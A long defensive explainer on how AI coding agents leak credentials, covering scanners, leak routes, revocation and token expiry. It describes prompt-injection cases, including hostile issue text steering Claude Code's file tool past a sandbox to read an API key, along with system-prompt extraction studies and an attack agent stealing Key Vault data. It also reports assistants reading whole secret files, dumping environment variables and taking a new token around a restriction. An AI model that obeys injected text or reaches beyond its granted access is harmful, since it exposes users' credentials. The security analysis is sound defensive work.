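JWTs can be short-lived, but some companies have issued JWTs that work like static keys. Supabase gave each new project two, which expire ten years after the project's creation, according to Supabase's *Introducing JWT Signing Keys*. The anon key has few privileges, and developers put it in web pages and mobile apps. The service_role key belongs on a server, and Apiiro counts it among the credentials that give direct access to a database.

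An older guide, Supabase's *Understanding API Keys*, shows the decoded claims of an anon key. The key was issued on 1 July 2021 (`iat` 1625137684) and expires on 1 July 2031 (`exp` 1940713684). Its lifetime of 315,576,000 seconds is only twelve hours shorter than that of the invented ten-year token in the unsafe invoice skill.

Supabase no longer gives these keys to new projects, but existing projects can keep using them for now. Supabase's *Migrating to publishable and secret API keys* gives early 2027 as the date for deprecating them, while another Supabase copy of the guide gives the end of 2026. The replacement keys start with `sb_publishable_` and `sb_secret_`.

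Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, still issues tokens that last ten years. Its *Authentication API* describes these "long-lived access tokens" alongside ordinary access tokens, which last 30 minutes. The page doesn't call the long-lived tokens JWTs. Home Assistant recommends them for connecting other services and for users who need a permanent token. A program can request a shorter lifetime, and the documentation's example requests 365 days.

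### How a scanner recognises a secret

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Credentials with a known format are the easiest to find. GitLab's personal tokens start with `glpat-` and Google's API keys with `AIza`, so a scanner can look for the prefix followed by the right number of characters. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of key, and new companies keep appearing. GitGuardian added 105 such rules in 2025. It found 113,000 leaked keys that year for one AI company, DeepSeek, and cites this as an example of protection lagging behind new services.

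For strings without a known format, many scanners measure Shannon entropy, which is higher when a string uses many different characters about equally often. If each character makes up a share p of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum taken over the different characters. A string of 32 characters, all different, scores log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The password `winter24` has eight different characters, so it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. So does `x7Kq9mTz`, which is much harder to guess, because the formula takes no account of whether the characters form a word.

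A string's entropy can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of its length, so a scanner that required 3.5 bits would miss every password of eleven characters or fewer, however random. Lowering the threshold would produce more false alarms, because ordinary identifiers and file hashes also look random. Scanners therefore also check the context, such as the word "password" next to the string. GitGuardian also uses a machine-learning model to remove harmless strings, and accepts that the model will sometimes discard a real secret.

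Some scanners then perform a live check. They send the credential to its issuer with a harmless request, such as listing the available models, and see whether the issuer accepts it. The scanner has to know which service the credential belongs to and be able to reach it. Hush classified 31% of the hardcoded secrets as bearer tokens for internal MCP servers. An outside scanner may not recognise the token or the server, and probably can't connect to the server. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the secrets it rates as critical have no live check, so a team that deals only with confirmed secrets would overlook them. The rating is GitGuardian's own, based on signals such as where the secret was found.

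The approved commands in Claude Code's settings file are difficult for both methods. A database password may come after `PGPASSWORD=` or `mysql -p`, where it is a short string in an ordinary command, with no prefix and often low entropy. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files in which it had found a secret:

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both scanners flagged the file | 300 | 27% |
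| Only gitleaks flagged it | 264 | 24% |
| Only TruffleHog flagged it | 343 | 31% |
| Neither flagged it | 215 | 19% |

iTnews gives the totals for each scanner (564 and 643) and the 215 that both missed, and the other rows follow by subtraction. A team that ran both scanners would have caught 81% of the files, against 50% or 57% with one. The real miss rate could be higher, because secrets that Apiiro itself failed to recognise aren't among the 1,122 files. A flagged file may also contain a second secret that the scanner missed.

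JWTs are easier to spot because they start with `eyJ`, but the format doesn't show how dangerous a token is. Supabase's two old keys, anon and service_role, look alike until a scanner decodes the payload and reads the role claim. A scanner that checks only the format will either flag every harmless anon key or ignore the service_role keys too. Supabase's new keys can be told apart by their prefixes alone. Decoding a JWT also lets a scanner read the exp claim and check whether the token has expired without a network request, which isn't possible with a random string.

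Blocking the settings file by name works even when a scanner wouldn't recognize the secret inside it. GitLab recommends adding the file to each project's .gitignore and, for customers on its paid plans, setting a rule that rejects any upload that adds a file with that name. But the rule checks only newly added files, so a developer can still upload changes to a copy that the repository already tracks, including a newly approved command with a token in it.

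## How does a running agent give up a credential it can read?

Keeping the settings file out of Git prevents the invoice token from being published with the code, but the token is still on the developer's machine, where the agent can read it. Many frameworks run skills directly in the user's environment. According to Chen and colleagues, an installed skill therefore has every privilege of the program that runs it, including access to environment variables and credential files, and nobody approves each credential separately. They call this ambient authority, a term from computer security. In the threat model of *AgentBouncer* (2026), a paper on restricting coding agents, the agent itself can also read the API keys and passwords in the development environment but must never expose them to untrusted remote servers.

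A credential can leak from this environment in three ways. The agent can send it to the company that runs the model during ordinary work, hostile text can lead the agent to reveal it, or another program on the machine can read it from the same place the agent does. In each case, a different trust boundary (a line that data should cross only after a check) fails.

### The agent sends it to the model provider

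Most coding agents run on the developer's machine, while the model runs on a provider's servers. When the agent opens a file, its framework puts the text into the next request to the model, just as it does with a script's printed output. A developer might keep several credentials together in a .env file like this one (the names are invented):

```
GITLAB_TOKEN=...
PRODUCTION_DB_PASSWORD=...
HR_SYSTEM_TOKEN=...
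REPORTING_KEY=...
```

If the agent needs only the first line but reads the whole file, all four credentials go to the provider.

The security company NordLayer described a case like this in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. Later, in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords and tokens. In one session, the assistant's output acknowledged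 the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

This is NordLayer's own account of sessions that its product AI Scout observed, and TechRadar names neither the customer nor the assistant. It is still believable, because coding agents routinely take each of these steps. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the credentials.

The failure occurred at the boundary between the developer's machine and the model provider. The team had opened that boundary on purpose, since the assistant can't work without sending code to the model, but nothing there separated code from passwords. The harm depends partly on how long the provider keeps requests and who can read them. The credential may also have been copied elsewhere. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* lists places a credential spreads to from the context window, including conversation history, execution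 logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages. If the agent writes the token into a command, the saved-approval file can also contain a copy.

Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have reduced the damage in the NordLayer case, because each session would have sent one credential instead of the whole collection. A rule that blocks the agent from reading the file would have reduced the damage further. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the agent's program enforces such a rule, whereas a sentence like "do not read secrets" in the project's instructions is "a preference, not enforcement". The handbook also recommends testing the rule by asking the agent to open the blocked file.

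People who are blocked from one access route may find another. In a second NordLayer case, an employee wanted pages from the company's Confluence site, but the approved MCP connection didn't seem to provide them. The employee asked the assistant whether a new API token would work instead. It did, and the company's agent could then use a credential that the security team hadn't planned for. TechRadar's summary says the agent bypassed the restriction, but it also says the employee suggested the method.

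### Hostile text leads the agent to reveal it

GitHub Actions is a service that runs a project's automated jobs, such as tests, on a temporary machine called a runner. Anthropic offers a version of Claude Code for it, which teams use to review proposed changes or sort bug reports. In a public project, strangers can write those reports, so the agent reads unvetted text on a machine that may hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and the API key billed for model use.

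Microsoft (2026), which owns GitHub, found that this setup kept secrets away from one of the agent's tools but not another. Anthropic had anticipated that hostile text might make the agent run a shell command that prints secrets. When people without permission to change the project could trigger a workflow, the action therefore ran shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it had removed the secrets. The file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox, in the agent's main process, which still had the API key among its environment variables. Hostile text could therefore direct the agent to read the key with that tool.

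Two other safeguards failed in Microsoft's test. The model would probably have refused to print an obvious API key, and GitHub masks credentials whose format it recognises. Both safeguards depend on what the credential looks like, so neither caught the altered key. *CapSeal* (2026) points out that a model can transform or paraphrase a credential as well as copy it.

Microsoft ran the test in its own laboratory workflow and doesn't report that anyone stole a key this way. It had begun the research after seeing real injection attempts in public projects, one of them in a comment that browsers hide but the model reads. Microsoft first had an AI model probe the action for an hour without the source code, which produced nothing useful. The researchers found the gap only after they gave the model the code and directed its analysis.

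Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code version 2.1.128. According to Microsoft, the file-reading tool now refuses to open certain system files. This blocks the known way to read the key, but the key is protected only if the list of forbidden files is complete. JWT libraries that blocked "none" but accepted "noNE" had the same weakness.

The material an agent reads should be kept separate from the instructions it follows, but a language model receives both as text in one context window and can confuse them. Ganesan adds that many safeguards run inside the process they are supposed to restrain, so text that takes control of the agent may be able to get around them too. In another 2026 incident he lists, a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several companies' coding agents, which then leaked secrets through GitHub itself.

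Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine all three of these capabilities:

- processing untrusted input
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside

An agent that runs the invoice skill can read the billing token. If it also reads customers' emails and can send replies, a customer could try to obtain the token by email. If the agent couldn't send anything out, it might still follow a hostile instruction in an email, but the token would have no direct way to reach the customer.

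An attacker can sometimes exploit a credential without obtaining it. In a 2025 case that Ganesan describes, a malicious bug report caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public one. The agent did this with a token that covered every repository the user could reach.

### Other software reads it from the same machine

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on the npm registry. Installing them ran the attackers' code, which searched the developer's computer for GitHub and npm tokens, private keys, cryptocurrency wallets and API keys in environment variables. According to *CVE-2025-10894*, an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the code posted what it found to a GitHub repository under the victim's account. The entry lists the severity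 as 9.6 out of 10. The attack became known as "s1ngularity", after the names of these repositories.

GitHub deleted most of the repositories quickly, but GitGuardian (2025) recovered their contents. It found 2,349 distinct secrets that had leaked within about 15 hours on 27 August, and about half still worked when it checked them. In its summary, it attributes the secrets to 1,079 developer machines, and Ganesan repeats that figure, but in GitGuardian's analysis 1,079 is the number of repositories. If one machine created several repositories, the number of victims would be lower.

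The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 worked. That is about 35 times as many secrets as in the first wave, because the repositories contained hardcoded credentials that their owners had expected to stay private.

Agents had a small part in the attack. The malicious code looked for AI command-line tools such as Claude and Gemini, and used them to search for files worth stealing. GitGuardian counted 366 systems where the code tried this, and on 95 of them (26%) the AI tool wrote the requested list of files. Some tools explicitly refused because the request looked like credential theft. GitGuardian suggests many of the other failures were refusals too, but a tool that crashed or wasn't logged in would also have produced no list. A refusal didn't make the credentials safe,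 because the malicious code also searched common locations by itself.

The separation between programs on one computer failed here. Desktop operating systems mainly protect user accounts from each other. A program a developer installs normally runs under the developer's account and can open most of the files the developer can. If an unattended agent can read a credential, malicious software under the same account usually can too.

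Many organisations leave copies of credentials in several places, which makes them easier to find. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes how a healthcare company secured its AI agents, reports that an audit found credentials in shell startup files, in .env files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

### Why telling the model to keep a token secret doesn't work

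A developer who puts the invoice token in a system prompt might add "never reveal this token to anyone". The token and the instruction are both text in the context window. The model will often follow the instruction, but no separate program checks whether its reply contains the token.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), guidance from a software security non-profit, advises developers to keep credentials out of the system prompt and not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP argues that a leaked prompt is harmful mainly because the developer put something sensitive in it, such as a password, or relied on the model to decide who may do what. Those decisions belong in ordinary software, where the same input always gives the same result and an auditor can check it.

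In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such an instruction helps. They gave four models known system prompts, had an automated agent try to extract them, and scored how closely the extracted text matched the originals in meaning, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | No defence | "Do not reveal" | Detailed warning about known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
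| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction reduced the average score by 6.0%, though Claude's score rose slightly. A long warning describing the known attack methods reduced the average by 18.4%. These models date from around the beginning of 2026, so newer ones may do better or worse.

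The paper's headline result, successful extraction from all 41 commercial models tested, is weaker than it sounds. For most models, the researchers had no original prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers. A model that always describes itself as helpful and honest could pass that test without revealing any hidden text. By the researchers' grading, 68% of the results contained only basic identity and general guidelines, and only one model, Grok, gave its prompt word for word.

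That distinction matters for credentials because a paraphrased token is useless. With a 2048-bit signing key, the invoice token from the table of claims is 588 characters long, and a service will reject it if a single character of the header or payload changes. The similarity scores therefore don't show how likely the token is to leak. But line 2 of the unsafe skill tells the model to put the token in every request, so the skill works only if the model can copy the token exactly. A model that can do that can also copy the token into a reply.

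There is some evidence that prompts of the kind agents use are harder to extract. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried an older extraction method on 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. It recovered less as the prompts grew longer and more complicated, and less again when a filter showed the attacker only the final answer. Their own improved method recovered more. They tested GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and measured how well an attacker could reconstruct the whole prompt, though someone who wants the billing token needs only one line of it. An agent with web access might also send that line out in a request, which a filter on its final answer wouldn't catch.

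Who can try to extract the token depends on how people use the agent. If the invoice skill runs only on the developer's laptop, the person typing the requests already has the token, so the danger comes from hostile text in what the agent reads. If the same prompt runs behind a public chat window, every visitor can ask for the token.

### Prompt, environment variable or file

The best-known advice is to move the token out of the prompt and into an environment variable or a .env file. The difference this makes varies by route:

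| | System prompt | Environment variable | File such as .env |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider receive it in ordinary use? | Yes, with every request | Only if a command prints it or the agent lists the variables | Only if the agent opens the file or a program prints the value |
| Can someone get it by making the model repeat its instructions? | Yes | No | No |
| Can hostile text lead the agent to it? | Yes, without using a tool to find it | Yes, if one of its tools can read the variable | Yes, if one of its tools can read the file |
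| Can other software on the machine read it? | Yes, if the prompt is in a local file or log | Often, and programs that the agent starts normally receive a copy | Usually, if it runs under the same account |

Moving the token from the prompt to an environment variable completely removes one way of losing it, because the model can't repeat a value that has never been in its context window. The token also stops going to the provider with every request, which helps for a skill that runs daily. But all three runtime routes remain open. In the NordLayer case the assistant listed every environment variable, in Microsoft's test the API key was in one, and the Nx attackers searched environment variables too.

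Environment variables also spread in ways developers may not expect, because a program normally passes a copy of all its variables to any program it starts. If the developer sets BILLING_TOKEN before starting the agent, the invoice script receives the token, but so do the test suite and any package installer the agent runs. An altered package like Nx could then read it without searching the disk.

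A .env file doesn't pass its contents on by itself, and a rule can block the agent from opening it. But many programs load the file into environment variables when they start, which brings back the copying problem. Blocking the file also doesn't help if the agent can run a script that prints its values. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes a control that recognises credentials by their names or the shape of their values. It would probably catch BILLING_TOKEN by its name, but it doesn't cover files and leaves GitHub tokens in place. It also misses secrets when neither the name nor the value looks like a credential, such as the password `winter24` in a variable named DB_LOGIN.

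If the agent runs the invoice script under the agent's own account, it can usually read the token from wherever the script gets it. A separate program can prevent this by holding the token and adding it to the request after the request leaves the agent.

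## What happens after a credential leaks, and how is it revoked?

Suppose the developer publishes the unsafe invoice skill on GitHub with the ten-year token still in SKILL.md. The harm depends mostly on whether somebody uses the token before the developer revokes it. Owners are often slow to revoke leaked tokens, even though thieves can use them very quickly.

### Five minutes from search to theft

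Microsoft described a fast theft in Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, gives the sequence:

1. An AI agent searched public GitHub repositories and found an application's client secret that still worked.
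2. With that secret, the agent signed in to Microsoft Entra ID, which manages accounts and issues tokens for Microsoft's cloud. It signed in as a service principal, the account that an application has inside an organisation.
3. The agent sent requests to Azure Key Vault, where organisations store passwords, keys and certificates. A batch of them failed because they used the wrong version of the programming interface.
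4. About 28 seconds later, the agent used the correct version and succeeded.

The agent began taking data five minutes after it started searching. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) concludes that the agent corrected its own mistake without human help. It also reports a more cautious claim from Microsoft, that the failures and successful retries are consistent with adaptive problem-solving. An ordinary script with a list of versions to try could leave similar traces.

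Infobae also stresses that this is one observed case, not an average. The five minutes are counted from the start of the search, so the secret may have been public for months before that. Other intrusions took longer. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions a case from the security company Barracuda in which an unused cloud key led to about ten compromised accounts over 44 hours before anyone noticed.

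Press accounts disagree about whether the agent in the five-minute case ran on ARTEX. ARTEX is an open-source framework, published in July 2026 for authorised security testing, that uses language-model agents to plan and carry out an attack towards a goal the operator sets. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли*, says that the attack used ARTEX, and Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) lists the case among ARTEX attacks. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general.

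Microsoft's summary of the 5 November post names ARTEX as the tool that attackers used to search GitHub, but refers only to "agents" when describing the later break-ins. Microsoft returned to the case on 25 November in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026). Help Net Security's report on that post, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), mentions only "an AI agent". Attackers therefore used ARTEX in the wider campaign, but it is unclear whether they used it in this theft.

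The stolen client secret was a bootstrap secret, a credential that a program uses to request access tokens from an issuer. Each token would have expired, but the agent could have requested another for as long as the secret worked. The Key Vault also held other credentials, so one leaked secret could expose many more.

Some thieves use stolen keys to pay for their own AI. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon found ARTEX agents that took API keys from exposed AI applications, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool, which the attackers used to pay for the model requests behind further thefts. Amazon learned this from the agents' records, which reached its decoy servers, and warns that the attackers didn't necessarily breach every target listed in those records.

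### Why the service accepts the thief

A stolen copy of the token passes all the billing service's checks because it is the same string. Static keys and client secrets have the same weakness because the provider only compares the value it receives with its own record. In each case, the log records the thief's request as a successful one from the rightful program, which Help Net Security describes as a valid credential producing a valid sign-in.

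Password guessing is much easier to detect than the use of a leaked credential. In one campaign that Microsoft described, a group it calls Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute. An alarm that counts failed sign-ins would catch this but miss a thief who signs in correctly the first time.

The network address from which a credential is used may reveal that it was stolen. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins to several organisations from a single address, using stolen application credentials. Each organisation alone might have noticed only one unfamiliar address, which is weak evidence of theft if its own agents run on cloud machines whose addresses change. Attackers can also change their addresses.

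A thief's activity after signing in can be more revealing than the sign-in itself. Microsoft says the ARTEX framework produces bursts of varied requests and rapid retries, which stand out in logs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reached a similar conclusion about such frameworks in general, but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

Defenders can also plant a canary, a fake credential or resource that no legitimate program has reason to touch. Any use of it is suspicious, even if the request looks normal. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud, all of which touched a canary, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and designed the test. Even if real attacks produce similar results, an alarm after five minutes could come too late to stop a theft as fast as the one Microsoft described.

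### Why deleting the line doesn't help

Deleting the token from SKILL.md leaves the old version in the Git history, because each commit is a complete snapshot of the files. If commit 40 contains the token and the developer deletes it in commit 41, anyone with a copy of the repository can still find it by running:

```
git log -p --all -S "Bearer eyJ"
```

This lists every commit on any branch that added or removed an occurrence of that text and shows the changed lines. The token therefore appears twice in the output, in the line that commit 40 added and in the line that commit 41 removed.

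The message on the second commit can also show thieves where to look if it describes the fix accurately. CYPFER's *A Quiet Shift in How Access Is Leaked* gives examples such as "redact exposed client secret", and describes a simple GitHub search that turned up a client secret after a later commit had removed it.

GitGuardian tested whether an agent without a secret scanner would search a repository's Git history. Its researchers put nine fake credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in old commits or on side branches. They gave the repository to a version of ARTEX that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. They used five prompts, some asking for exposed secrets and others asking only for a security assessment.

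According to Antipov, the researchers ran the test 15 times. The agent started a search in nine of those runs and found eight of the nine credentials each time. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One credential it found was an Amazon cloud key that the researchers had deleted one commit after adding it.

The result is often shortened to "eight of nine", which leaves out the six runs in which the agent didn't search. If those count as finding nothing, the agent found 72 of a possible 135 credentials, or 53%. The runs show that deleting a key in the next commit gives little protection once an agent starts looking, but they all used the same small repository, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed in a large one. GitGuardian counted about 45 attack frameworks, including variants, and only four came with a secret scanner. Most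 could search without one, because ordinary shell commands are enough.

The agent missed a credential in a commit that no longer belonged to any branch. The command above would miss it too, because it covers only commits reachable from a branch or another named reference. Someone who saved the commit's identifier may still be able to open it on GitHub.

Claude refused to use the credentials it found, so the test ended there. That refusal offers owners little protection, because ARTEX can run on any language model, including models stripped of their safeguards (@IT, *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*).

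The developer can rewrite the repository's history to remove the token from commit 40. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit's identifier, so this change replaces commit 40 and every commit after it. Existing clones and forks keep the old commits. Thomas notes in *Cinq minutes pour voler des données* that erasing the history is no substitute for replacing the key. Rewriting the history makes sense as a clean-up once the token no longer works.

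### How long leaked secrets keep working

Many owners never revoke their leaked credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

A rough calculation shows how slow this is. The secrets were between three and four years old at the retest, so take 3.5 years as typical. If owners revoked a constant share each year, the share surviving a year would be

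0.64^(1/3.5) ≈ 0.88

About 12% would stop working each year, and half would still work after about five and a half years. But owners probably revoke secrets fastest in the first days, so a secret that still works after a year may last longer than this estimate.

The figure leaves out secrets that owners revoked before GitGuardian's first check, tokens that had expired by then, and credential types that GitGuardian can't test. Some of the keys that still work may belong to abandoned test accounts with nothing worth stealing. But a thief who searches old commits can expect to find some working keys.

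Lack of warning only partly explains why leaked keys stay active. GitGuardian has sent nearly 12 million emails to about 6 million developers whose secrets it found in public. An owner who gets such an email may think that deleting the key from the code was enough, or may fear breaking a program that still uses the key.

### Revoking each kind of credential

How the owner can revoke a credential depends on how the service checks it.

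| Credential | What the owner does | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | Cancels it at the provider | The key itself, for as long as the provider's servers take to update |
| Client secret or refresh token | Cancels it at the issuer | Access tokens that the issuer has already provided, until they expire |
| Access token that the service looks up | Cancels it at the issuer | The token itself, if the service has saved an earlier answer |
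| JWT that the service checks by itself | Uses one of the three methods below | The token, until exp, if the owner uses none of them |
| Signing key | Makes every service stop trusting it | Forged tokens, at any service that hasn't changed yet |

Static keys are the simplest credentials to revoke because the provider checks each key against its records and only has to cancel the matching record. The billing service checks the ten-year JWT by itself and keeps no such record, so it will accept the token until December 2036, even if the issuer's staff know it was stolen.

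The service keeps a **deny-list** of revoked tokens, identified by the jti claim. After checking a token's signature, it rejects the token if its jti is on the list. The developer can read the jti, `inv-0001`, from the leaked token and ask the service's operators to add it. The jti claim is optional, so if a token doesn't have one, the operators can list a hash of its header and payload instead. They can also reject every token for invoice-skill with an iat before a certain time, which helps if they don't know how many tokens leaked.

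An entry has to stay on the list until its token expires, plus any leeway for clocks. If a company revokes 20 tokens a day and each lasts 900 seconds with three minutes of leeway, the average length of the list is at most

20 × 1,080 / 86,400 = 0.25 entries

With ten-year tokens, the list would grow to about 73,000 entries. A database can hold that easily, but every service that accepts the tokens needs an up-to-date copy or a way to query the list.

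The OAuth standard Token Introspection (RFC 7662) defines how a service can ask a token's issuer whether the token is still valid. The service sends the token and receives a reply containing `"active": true` or `"active": false`. The issuer can therefore revoke a token in one place, and every service that asks will receive the updated status. But the service now depends on a network call, and its operators have to decide what happens when the issuer doesn't respond. If the service accepts tokens it can't check, revoked ones will work during the outage, but if it refuses them, nobody can use the service until the issuer recovers.

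Services can save the issuer's replies for a short time. If the invoice skill makes 30 requests in a minute and the service saves each reply for 60 seconds, the service contacts the issuer once instead of 30 times. A revoked token may then keep working for up to a minute. Saving replies for ten minutes would reduce the traffic further but would give a thief twice as long as the agent in Microsoft's case needed.

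The issuer can revoke a leaked token by signing with a new key and having every service stop trusting the old one. The leaked token then fails the signature check, but so does every other token signed with the old key, and all of them need replacing. Programs that request tokens at runtime can get new ones automatically, while developers who pasted tokens into files have to replace each one by hand. Services that download the issuer's public keys often save a copy, so they may keep accepting the leaked token until they download the keys again.

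A service can reject a single leaked token by checking a deny-list or querying the issuer. Either method disrupts other users much less than withdrawing the key, which is the fallback for a service that supports neither.

### When the signing key itself leaks

Withdrawal is unavoidable if the thief has the signing key. Suppose the billing issuer's private key leaks in December 2026. On 1 January 2027, the thief could sign this payload:

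```
{"iss": "billing-auth", "sub": "finance-admin",
 "aud": "billing-api", "scope": "invoices:read invoices:write",
 "iat": 1798761600, "exp": 1798762500, "jti": "inv-7731"}
```

The forged token lasts 900 seconds, like the safe token in the table of claims, and the service can't detect the forgery from the token's signature or claims. When the token expires at 00:15, the thief can sign another. Expiry gives no protection because the thief chooses the expiry time. Rejecting tokens that last more than 15 minutes wouldn't help either, since the thief also chooses the issue time (`iat`).

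A deny-list fails for a similar reason. The operators can block `inv-7731` once they know about it, but the next forgery will have a different jti. Asking the issuer whether a token is active works only if the issuer keeps a record of the tokens it has made. An issuer that only checks the signature would report the forgery as active. A record of issued tokens also helps investigators, because a jti that appears in the service's log but not in the issuer's record probably belongs to a forgery.

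During a routine key change, services can accept both the old and new keys until the last old token expires, which avoids disruption. After a leak, the thief could keep forging tokens during that overlap, so the issuer has to withdraw the old key at once and accept that legitimate tokens signed with it will fail too. With HS256, each service also holds the signing secret, so the operators must replace it everywhere, including at the service that leaked it.

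### The order of response

Help Net Security advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before they replace it, and to check the logs afterwards. For the invoice skill, the full procedure would look like this:

1. **Identify the dependants.** The developer decodes the token to see which service accepts it and what it permits, then lists everything that uses it. There may be a nightly job or a colleague's copy of the skill as well as the original.
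2. **Issue the replacement.** The developer obtains a new credential with no more permissions than the task needs and gives it to each dependant. If it goes into SKILL.md again, the next upload will leak it too.
3. **Revoke the old credential.** The developer then sends a harmless request with the old token. A 401 error confirms that the service refuses it.
4. **Check the logs.** The search should start from the date of the commit that exposed the token, which may be long before anyone noticed. It should cover anything the intruder created as well as anything the intruder read.

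This order avoids an outage, but the stolen credential keeps working during the first two steps. If a company makes such changes once a week, the wait after a leak at a random moment averages three and a half days, about 1,000 times as long as the theft in Microsoft's case took. Infobae reports that GitHub's documentation recommends replacing an exposed credential immediately.

The sensible choice depends on what the credential gives access to. If a public secret gives access to production systems or other credentials, the owner should revoke it first and repair the dependants afterwards, because an hour's outage is usually better than an hour's exposure. A team that already keeps a list of dependants can do steps 1 to 3 within minutes and may not have to choose. An unused key, like the one in the Barracuda case, has no dependants to repair, and its owner could have revoked it long before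 the theft.

Skipping step 3 can lead to a second attack with the same credential. In May 2026, someone used stolen GitHub Actions secrets belonging to Microsoft to publish malicious packages. The packages soon disappeared from the registry, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. The same attacker then seems to have used the secrets to compromise 73 more repositories.

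Step 4 matters because an intruder may no longer need the original credential. @IT summarises a case from Microsoft's 25 November post in which intruders added their own credentials to an application and gave it the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra ID. Revoking the secret they used to get in would have left those new credentials working. The owner has to remove every key, account and role that the intruder added. A token limited to `invoices:read` shouldn't let a thief add credentials or assign roles, although the thief could still copy the invoices.

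If the intruder reached a secret store such as Key Vault, the owner should treat each secret the intruder read as leaked and repeat the procedure for it. Microsoft's incident response team warns that attacks on Key Vault often leave little evidence unless the organisation had turned on detailed logging beforehand. Without those logs, the owner can't tell which secrets the intruder read and has to replace every secret that the stolen credential gave access to.

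## How much does a short expiry reduce the exposure?

Someone has to notice a leak before they can revoke the token, but the token expires whether or not anyone notices. How much this reduces the exposure depends mainly on how long the token lasts compared with how long the thief takes to use it.

### A model of one stolen token

This illustrative model uses assumed inputs. An agent works continuously and replaces its token every L minutes, when the old one expires. A thief copies the token at a random moment, so the token's age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to L minutes, and first uses the copy D minutes later.

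The copy still works if its age at the theft was less than L − D. The probability of that is

P = max(0, 1 − D/L)

A token stolen at age a has L − D − a minutes left when the thief first uses it, or none if that number is negative. Averaging over all possible ages gives the expected usable time:

E = (1/L) ∫₀^(L−D) (L − D − a) da = (L − D)² / (2L)

This holds when L is greater than D. Otherwise the expected time is zero.

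A thief who needs five minutes to start using a stolen 15-minute token can use it only if the theft happened in the first 10 minutes of the token's life. If theft is equally likely at any point, the probability is 10/15, or 67%. Tokens that still work have five minutes left on average when the thief starts using them, so the expected usable time across all thefts is 67% of five minutes, or 3.3 minutes. The table gives the probability and the expected usable time for other cases.

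| Delay before first use | 5-minute token | 15-minute token | 60-minute token | Ten-year token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80%, 1.6 min | 93%, 6.5 min | 98%, 29 min | Almost 100%, 5 years |
| 5 minutes | 0%, none | 67%, 3.3 min | 92%, 25 min | Almost 100%, 5 years |
| 30 minutes | 0%, none | 0%, none | 50%, 7.5 min | Almost 100%, 5 years |
| 1 day | 0%, none | 0%, none | 0%, none | 99.97%, 5 years |

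Expiry is therefore a strong defence against a thief who later finds a copy in a Git history, an old log or a backup. Most of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026, but a 60-minute token in the same commits would have expired within an hour. Expiry is a much weaker defence against a thief who acts at once. A 60-minute token would almost always still work in a theft as fast as the five-minute one that Microsoft described.

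With a five-minute delay, shortening the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 15 cuts the expected usable time by 87%, but it cuts the chance that the token works at all by only 27%, to 67%. The shorter lifetime therefore helps a lot against a thief who needs time to copy a large archive, but much less against one who needs only a single request to send a fraudulent payment.

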